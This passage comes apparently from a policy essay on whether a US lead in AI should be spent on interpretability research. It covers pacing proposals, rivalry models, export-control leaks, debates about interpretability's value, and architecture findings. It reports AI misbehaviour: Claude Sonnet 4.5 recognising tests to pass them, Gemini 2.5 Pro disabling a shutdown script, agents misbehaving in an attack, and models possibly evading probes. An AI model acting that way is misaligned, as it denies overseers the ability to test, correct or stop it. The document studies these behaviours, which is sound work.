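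The companies' disclosures about these pauses concern security and containment much more than interpretability. OpenAI made restarting training in September conditional on additional safeguards, but set no goal for explaining why its agents had misbehaved. The summer pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, and each company stopped only part of its work. The pauses show that companies will give up some time after an alarming incident, which is a weaker commitment than planning to spend a lead on research.

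In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for much more time, arguing that developers should slow the pace at which they improve their models because AI is now helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could behave. In a 2025 footnote, he had predicted that proof of danger would probably come from looking inside a model, but the behaviour of OpenAI's agents did more to change his mind.

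He also explains why a delay is more useful now than in 2023, when people first proposed one. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, a leader should save its lead until the models worth studying exist, and then spend it on studying them before models become too dangerous.

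Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Only part of that time would go to interpretability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants AI companies to use it for alignment, testing and "operational excellence", which means running their own processes more carefully.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and check what it does. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. By the arithmetic above, a delay of a year or two would use up the present lead unless China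 also slowed down or export controls held it back much more.

The danger Amodei describes would arrive before most of the added lead he wants over China. He fears that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, but The Indian Express reports that he wants to widen the lead over the next three to five years, to create room for negotiating limits.

In November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace the frontier more generally. He also writes that Anthropic has given up substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points. In his reply to Calvin, his examples included delaying a Mythos model. Mowshowitz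 accepts that such decisions were costly, but thinks circumstances forced some of them on the company.

### Whether rivals would wait

China has shown little interest in helping the United States slow down safely. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei never considers how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

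Formal work suggests that whether a leader can safely spend its lead on gaining understanding depends on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a leader and a laggard that can each deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits to deploy unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard may not wait, in which case a leader relying on its lead would face a dangerous system sooner than the length of that lead suggests.

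The New Indian Express describes another two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Its columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes this situation but relies on the wrong remedy, because in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. That is a good argument for sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, but it does not defeat the case for chip controls, which only need to slow the sprint to give the leader a buffer.

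Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that both sides could hold back. He supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, it adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which few benefits would justify. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

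A government that assumes its rival will cheat can bring about the race it fears. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever its rival does. He also thinks that using up a lead, which he calls "burning" it, can provide only limited time. If every country races to build a lead it can later burn, none of them may end up with much of a lead. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. The hotline could help each side learn what the other fears, but it does not limit how fast either moves.

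### Leaks in the lead

Anthropic itself documents ways around the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so the controls do not prevent this.

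Amodei replied to ChinaTalk that controls do not have to stop every chip. He expected Chinese companies to smuggle in tens of thousands, but a million chips would cost close to $100 billion and be much harder to hide. That is a reasonable answer on smuggling, but a company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to hide them. Congress would have to change the law to stop such rentals, and distillation would remain a separate problem.

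### The temptation to press on

The leader has its own reasons not to stop. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. It was also preparing to go public and telling people that its total market could be worth $30 trillion. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to keep extending its lead, since it can never be sure that it is far enough ahead to stop.

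Amodei answers that the law can bind all the American companies at once, so none of them loses by being careful. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his September proposal within two days, but Trump rejected a slowdown.

Legislators would also have to say what they were limiting. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express questions Amodei's comparison with the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

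Evaluators embedded in AI companies could tell the difference, and Amodei considers them essential for verifying any agreement. Anthropic has begun working with some. But Mowshowitz wrote in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

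## The view that understanding brings little edge

The plan to use a lead for interpretability research assumes that developers would learn a great deal in the extra time, and that the knowledge would be useful. Sceptics question both. Some think nobody will ever fully understand a large model. Others note that developers keep improving their models without understanding them. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, values the research but has found that simple methods often beat elaborate ones. These claims have different consequences for strategy, and a person can accept one without the others.

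### Too complex to explain

A month after Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott answered it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They start from the premise that an AI model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts and countless weak connections between them. Such a system behaves in ways that its separate parts do not, so scientists usually study it at a higher level. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

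People often cannot explain their own choices. A driver may be unable to say why they took one parking space rather than the one next to it, because too many small influences went into the decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott think frontier models have reached a similar level of complexity. They describe the idea that a model reasons in steps a person could follow as only an assumption.

Hendrycks and Hiscott next argue that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so an explanation a person could work with would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If anyone could write one, developers could probably shrink the model too, and stop paying for most of its computing power. They quote a 2018 interview in which Hinton made a similar point about recognising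 pedestrians in images. He said that if there were simple rules for doing it, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

A short explanation of a model tends to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers. Researchers might summarise a driving system by saying that it brakes for people in the road. That could be right almost every time and still be no guide to what the car will do when it meets a person in a dinosaur costume. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases like this, which are also where the risks often lie. A short explanation would therefore be least useful for predicting risky behaviour.

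Skeptics also point to a decade of disappointing results. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. But a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months looking for the components that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. The components the team found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and advise strategists to assume that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed.

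Some of the best evidence for their pessimism has since come from researchers who would like full understanding to be possible. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Models in one family read a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest. To explain a model, ARC's researchers try to work out its accuracy from its parameters, without running it on examples.

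They then count how many surprising facts the explanation relies on, measured in bits. A fact that could equally well have gone either way, such as whether a parameter is positive or negative, costs one bit. For a model with 10 parameters, the total was about 40 bits:

- The signs of the parameters, and the sizes of four of them, cost 14 bits.
- Finding which of two coefficients was larger, in four regions of the possible inputs, cost 4 bits.
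- Finding that two pairs of coefficients matched to within one part in 2,048 cost about 22 bits.

ARC says it fully understands a model when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model during training. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard. The explanation also predicted that the model would make one mistake in about 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate.

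The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers have not yet managed to understand a model with 432 parameters, which gets 95.3 percent of lists right. They worked out roughly what five of the model's 16 neurons do, but most of the others have too many connections for the same approach to work. Modern language models, which can all do this task easily, have billions of parameters.

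Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still thinks full understanding is worth pursuing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from late 2025, he compares his team's recent explanations of simple language model behaviours with one from 2022. The 2022 explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

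But Gao's team gets these results by training new models to be easy to interpret, not by explaining the models that companies sell. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's own account of the work, calls it "a very ambitious bet". Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

The better reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that a partial explanation can settle a particular decision. A bank that wants to know whether a model turned down an applicant because of her postcode doesn't need a summary of everything the model does. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also argue that partial insights can rule out some hypotheses about why a model fails and help developers design a fix. ARC's unfinished analysis was useful in this way, because the researchers extended what they had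 learned from five neurons to build a larger network by hand that gets 99 percent of lists right.

Partial explanations are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Researchers who find that the postcode affected the bank's decision have answered the question, but if they find no effect, the postcode may still have had one through some part of the model they haven't explained. A commenter on Gao's essay similarly argues that a perfect answer to even one question would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns that when researchers find a mechanism that reproduces a behaviour, other mechanisms in the model could often produce the same behaviour.

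The argument from complexity is therefore strongest against guarantees, such as a certificate that a model will never deceive its users. A country that paused until it could issue one might wait forever, but it would not need to worry about a rival issuing one first, because the rival would face the same obstacle. The research could still be useful to a country that wanted answers to narrower questions.

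Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend representation engineering, a top-down approach to understanding AI models that Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a property such as honesty, then use it to steer the model. Models largely keep their overall behaviour even when researchers remove whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as a sign that a network's organisation matters more than its individual components. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used the approach to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to recall dangerous knowledge.

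Hendrycks and Hiscott would move money and talent from one interpretability method to another, so a government could take their advice and still hope to gain an advantage from understanding AI systems.

### Progress without understanding

A stronger challenge to that hope is that AI developers have not needed to understand their models so far. The computer scientist Rich Sutton makes a well-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computing power have always ended up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

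Chess researchers spent years trying to use what people understood about the game, but the computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. Some entrants to a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s built in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

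Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge into AI systems because it helps at first and is satisfying. But they work as if the available computing power were fixed, when it grows as computing gets cheaper. Eventually their approach stops improving, and one based on search or learning overtakes it.

Large language models fit the pattern. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that machine learning advanced over the past decade because people gave simple, flexible algorithms vast amounts of data and computing power, not because anyone carefully designed a good network. Analysts of US-China competition tend to reason the same way. IFP estimates the American lead from compute alone, Clancy and Naugle leave understanding out of their measures of national power, and Chan gives more weight to how quickly companies adopt AI. If they are right, a government that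 wants to win should spend additional money on chips or deployment.

Sutton's history does not quite support that conclusion. His examples show researchers losing when they build their own knowledge into a system. Interpretability researchers mostly study what a system has learned by itself, which they can do without changing its training. But Sutton also writes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. That claim is closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument than to the history of computer chess.

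The evidence that opaque models succeed also comes from a biased sample of uses. Companies began with tasks where opacity does little harm. A programmer can run the code that a model writes, and someone who asks for a draft email can read it before sending it. Success in these uses is weak evidence that opaque models will succeed in lending or weapons, where a mistake does more harm and may be harder to spot.

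Orgad and colleagues also argue that some failures, such as making things up, bias, and breaking down under deliberate attack, persist or even get worse as models grow. Testing can detect these failures but does not explain them. This is a good reason to look for the causes, although it does not show that interpretability researchers will find them, or that they will do so before someone finds a fix by accident.

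Unreliable behaviour has already held back one product, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that corrected such behaviour sooner than its rivals would have a real advantage, whether it did so by explaining the behaviour or by trial and error. Nobody has shown which method is faster.

People may also tolerate more opacity than the reply assumes, as patients did with aspirin. AI models may be a harder case, because developers replace them every few months, before any one model builds up a long record of safe use.

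Interpretability research is at least cheap enough that governments don't have to choose between it and chips. The Pentagon's $40 million for AI Forge is about 0.006 percent of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Skilled researchers are scarcer than money, and Sutton warned that time spent on one approach is time not spent on another. An interpretability programme that took the best engineers away from training models could slow a company down.

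### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Nanda, who worked out how the small model did modular addition, once hoped that researchers could extend this kind of analysis until they understood everything important in a large model. He told 80,000 Hours that this hope "hasn't really panned out". He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium one. Unlike Hendrycks, he does not want the field to scale down its work.

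His team explained its change of direction in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, which it says still feels far out of reach. One obstacle is that when researchers disable a component to see what it does, other components may compensate and hide the effect. Another is that models now write long chains of thought and use software tools, so researchers have much more to explain than a single answer.

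The team also stopped scoring its work by how accurately its sparse autoencoders could reproduce a model's activations from a few features. It spent much of 2024 improving those scores, but the researchers could not say what a better score was good for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had to try the autoencoders on practical tasks to find that they were good for discovering the unexpected but worse than simpler tools at detecting a known concept.

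It kept the simpler tools, including probes and steering, and it still uses sparse autoencoders for discovery. It now judges a project by whether it helps with a practical problem:

1. The researchers choose a goal that matters for future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they know someone is testing them.
2. They pick a "proxy task", which is something they can try on today's models and which would count as progress towards the goal. For instance, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover what it is.
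3. They try the cheapest methods first, such as rewording a prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working. If they can't find a task that the idea helps with, they should usually drop it. The team warns that a proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test but miss a model that lies strategically.

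The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and used the difference to represent awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this difference from the activations while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. The method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8 percent is only a rough measure of how it would behave in real use.

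Anthropic's researchers understood very little about how the model recognised tests, but the intervention still exposed a problem that the tests had missed. Sparse autoencoders did not do better, despite the effort that had gone into them. The successful method is closer to the top-down work that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to reverse-engineering. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

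In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers investigated apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to look inside the model. They gave it a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Any company could have run the same experiment without an interpretability team.

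Gao replies that a simple fix may stop working without warning. He compares relying on one to changing settings in a broken program until it runs again, without knowing which change helped. Future models will probably be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. A commenter on his essay warns that if developers use a probe to decide which models to keep, they may select models that hide what the probe is meant to detect. The commenter thinks fuller understanding might be harder to evade, though nobody has yet achieved enough of it to find out.

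Others worry that researchers will abandon work whose benefits nobody can predict. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance what their theories would be good for, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both could be right, since a field can support both kinds of researcher. But a company hoping for a commercial edge has much less reason than a university to pay for work with no foreseeable use.

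In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They reported that 21.8 percent of submissions to a 2025 workshop on practical interpretability drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being practical enough. But they also defended exploratory work, because later researchers may build on it. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treated the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six directions for the field, each with its own trade-offs. It still lists as an open problem when anyone needs a mechanistic understanding of a model.

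If simple tools provide most of the benefit, they are unlikely to give anyone a lasting lead. A competitor that reads how Anthropic suppressed test awareness can try the same method on its own model with two prompts. Access to the best models is much harder to copy. Google DeepMind says the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet work succeeded partly because it was among the first to study each new frontier model and had access to private training data. In that case, Bau and colleagues have cause and effect reversed, and the companies that already lead are best placed to understand the models.

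## Does understanding a model help to build a better one?

Even if the leading companies are best placed to understand their models, this helps them stay ahead only if they can use what they learn. The most obvious use would be to build a better model. Developers can study training, to learn how a model's performance depends on its size, data and settings, or they can study a trained model, to learn what it computes. Knowledge about training has saved developers a great deal of computing power. Interpretability research mostly produces knowledge about trained models, and there is less evidence that this knowledge helps developers build better ones.

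### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how well a much larger run will go. At an early 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled measuring these trends at OpenAI when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. He and his future co-founders forecast that the trends would still hold for models costing as much as $10 billion. People who believed this forecast had a reason to spend heavily on training years before they could see the results.

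Scaling laws also help developers decide how to use their training compute, which is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their formula would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla researchers found in 2022 that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so the same developer should increase each tenfold.

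*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 a developer using the old formula would have needed 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, which implies that a 3.7-fold advantage is worth about six. But Gundlach and colleagues don't know how many developers used the old formula, so the saving may have been smaller.

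Most of the progress they measured came from elsewhere. They estimate that an LSTM, an older kind of network, would have needed 3,360 times as much compute as a 2023 model to perform equally well. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352. They extrapolated these figures from models with at most 29 million parameters. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, years before anyone could explain much of what a transformer computes, so the largest gain owed little to interpretability.

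The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale, from about 8 times to 29 times as the researchers raised the performance target. They infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped smaller ones. If so, the same discovery can be worth more to the United States than to China, even when both know about it.

### Finding the right settings on a small model

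Before training a model, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, so they need to find good settings on smaller models. But the best settings usually change with size. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the researchers widened a network from 256 neurons per layer to 8,192.

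A toy network shows why. Suppose it has one layer of n neurons and multiplies its input x by V·U, where U and V are lists of n numbers. A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output then includes the term

θ(U·U)x.

If the numbers in U are each around 1 in size, U·U is about n. The same training step therefore changes the output 32 times as much at a width of 8,192 as at 256, and a learning rate that works at the smaller width can make training fail at the larger one. Yang and colleagues divide the learning rate for V by n, which reduces the term to about θx at any width. They derive similar rules for every layer of a transformer.

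The researchers tested the method by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and copying its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the main training run. The resulting model beat OpenAI's published model of the same size and was comparable to one with 13 billion parameters. The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the new model used more precise arithmetic. The researchers also retrained the original model as a check, but discovered too late that they had given it a different kind of attention.

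More recent work suggests that the savings are real but the theory is incomplete. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a new training method with a rule for transferring settings was 1.58 times as efficient as the baseline at the largest scale tested. Without the rule, the method was only 0.7 times as efficient. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings don't carry over unchanged to longer training runs.

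A developer can use all of these methods without knowing what any feature represents. They are a good reason to study training scientifically, but they provide little evidence about whether a company should pay people to look inside its finished models.

### Induction heads and the models built to imitate them

In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later "Priya", an induction head finds the earlier mention and copies the word that followed, "Raman". The researchers argued that this ability explains much of how transformers learn from examples in a prompt.

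Other researchers were then trying to replace the transformer with state space models. A transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size. It needs less computation, but early versions were worse at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why state space models did worse than attention at language modeling. They showed small models a string of symbols and asked which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in the string. A model with attention always answered correctly, while two state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular symbol or compare symbols far apart. They designed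 a new layer, H3, to do both, and it solved the task perfectly.

They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

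H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the transformer. But adding them to Gated State Spaces worked almost as well, so little of that improvement was due to H3 itself.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used induction heads and a copying task to diagnose a further weakness. Earlier state space models updated their summary by the same fixed rule for every word, so they couldn't retain information selectively. In Mamba, each word affects how much the model keeps or discards. Gu and Dao report that a Mamba model with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Nvidia and IBM have since used Mamba layers in models they have released.

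Interpretability gave these researchers a simple test and a reason to think the test mattered for real language, but they also needed other ideas. The copying task was older than the research on induction heads, Mamba's mechanism for filtering what it stores resembles the gates in an LSTM, and Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm to make it run quickly on graphics chips. Nobody has measured how much longer they would have taken without the research on induction heads.

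### Attention sinks

Another finding about trained models led more directly to a change in a commercial design. Transformers often give a lot of attention to the first token (a word or part of one) in a text, even when it carries almost no meaning. Xiao and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

The usual explanation is arithmetic. An attention head gives each available token j a score sⱼ, then converts the scores into shares of its attention:

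share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The shares of attention that a head gives to the tokens in a text must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The excess goes to the first few tokens, which are called attention sinks. Developers had been saving memory by discarding the oldest tokens in a long text, but performance collapsed when this removed the sinks. Xiao and colleagues kept the sinks along with the most recent tokens, which let existing models handle texts of up to four million tokens without retraining.

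OpenAI changed the formula itself in its open-weight gpt-oss models by adding a number b, which each head learns in training:

share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

The shares can now add up to less than 1. For example, if three tokens each score −2, the old formula gives each a third of the attention, but with b set to 2, each gets less than 2 percent and the head does almost nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the change to attention sinks and cites the research. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has a similar term.

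It is less clear that the change made the models better. OpenAI gives no figure for its effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compared several designs of this type in small models and found that they performed about equally well. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss may still rely on extremely large activations at the first token. The benefit may lie in engineering, since Su and colleagues report that the extreme values associated with sinks can destabilize training and make it harder to run models with less precise arithmetic, which uses less computing power.

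In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team multiplied the output of each attention head by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads reduced perplexity only to 5.95. Alibaba then used the gates in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025.

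The gates also cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent. Qiu and colleagues found the improvement by comparing about 30 variants of their models to see where gating, an old technique, helped most. They had not set out to remove attention sinks, and interpretability helped to explain the improvement after they had found it.

Developers usually seem to improve models without relying on interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues write that architectures still improve largely through trial and error, and hope that interpretability will narrow the search. They also point to a 2024 study, which found that most papers citing interpretability research do not credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

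### Using features to guide training

Some researchers now use a model's features in training it. The most detailed results come from Goodfire, McGrath's interpretability start-up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to stop Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, from hallucinating, or stating false claims as fact. Checking each claim is expensive, so they taught probes to do it:

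1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web to check claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers trained a probe to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations.
2. When the probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and training reinforced the better ones. These probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which made it harder for the model to earn a good score by changing its activations instead of its answers.

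The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer errors on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 corrections for each flagged claim and chose the best. The original Gemma, without retraining, hallucinated about 31 percent less with the probes and inserted corrections.

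The cost saving is more impressive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,064. With 256 attempted corrections to choose from, the probes also outperformed Gemma's grading of its own attempts by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its own grading did not capture.

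All the researchers work for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result. They used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to produce the final scores, although they checked samples by hand. Gemma's other abilities barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. The researchers concede that with more training, a model might learn to evade the probes. A method that makes training signals 90 times cheaper would still be useful if it works on frontier models and on problems other than hallucination.

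Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes another way to use internal patterns in training. Researchers represented a trait, such as flattering the user, as a vector, meaning a difference in activations, much as in the work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then fine-tuned two small open-weight models on data that would normally encourage the trait, adding the vector to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already pushed the model towards the trait, training put less pressure on the parameters to change in that direction.

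In one experiment, researchers added a vector associated with unwanted traits to a model during training. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with subtracting the vector from a finished model. Both uses of the vector reduced the unwanted traits, but adding it during training did less damage to the model's general ability. The experiment shows that developers can prevent some side effects of bad data, but not that the method would make a model trained on good data more capable.

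Interpretability can also help developers choose training data. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that used them to remove harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33 percent of the original data. But they also report that on the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

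### Learning from what a model knows

A company could also benefit from understanding a model by learning from it, as Bau and colleagues hope. Their main example is AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its activations that distinguished the moves it chose from worse ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

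Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the final round than in the first. Orgad and colleagues count the study among the best-validated uses of interpretability, which seems generous because it had only four participants and no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved as much by studying AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen at random. Agreeing with AlphaZero on selected puzzles also doesn't show that they would win more games.

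The evidence from biology is at an earlier stage. Researchers found that some features in Evo 2, the model trained on DNA, mark where the coding parts of a gene begin and end. Biologists could recognise these features because they already knew about gene structure. The features confirm that the model learned real biology, and they can help annotate a genome that nobody has studied closely. A feature for something unknown would be more valuable but much harder to recognise, and biologists would need laboratory experiments to confirm it.

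### The commercial record

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that mechanistic interpretability "had no commercial value" for the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that commercial value was only starting to appear "a little bit in the distance". Anthropic funded a team throughout and published all of its work because he considered the knowledge a public good. The company still became one of the leading developers in those years.

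Investors have become more optimistic. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and a $150 million round in February 2026 that valued it at $1.25 billion. These figures come from the company and reflect what investors expect it to earn rather than its revenue.

Better evidence would be a buyer that chose one frontier model over another because its developer could explain it, but there does not seem to be a well-documented case. Goodfire has described a different kind of customer, the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which uses probes to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. Rakuten wanted a cheap and accurate filter, and a company can attach one like it to any open-weight model, even if the model's developer has done no interpretability research.

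## Does looking inside find what testing misses?

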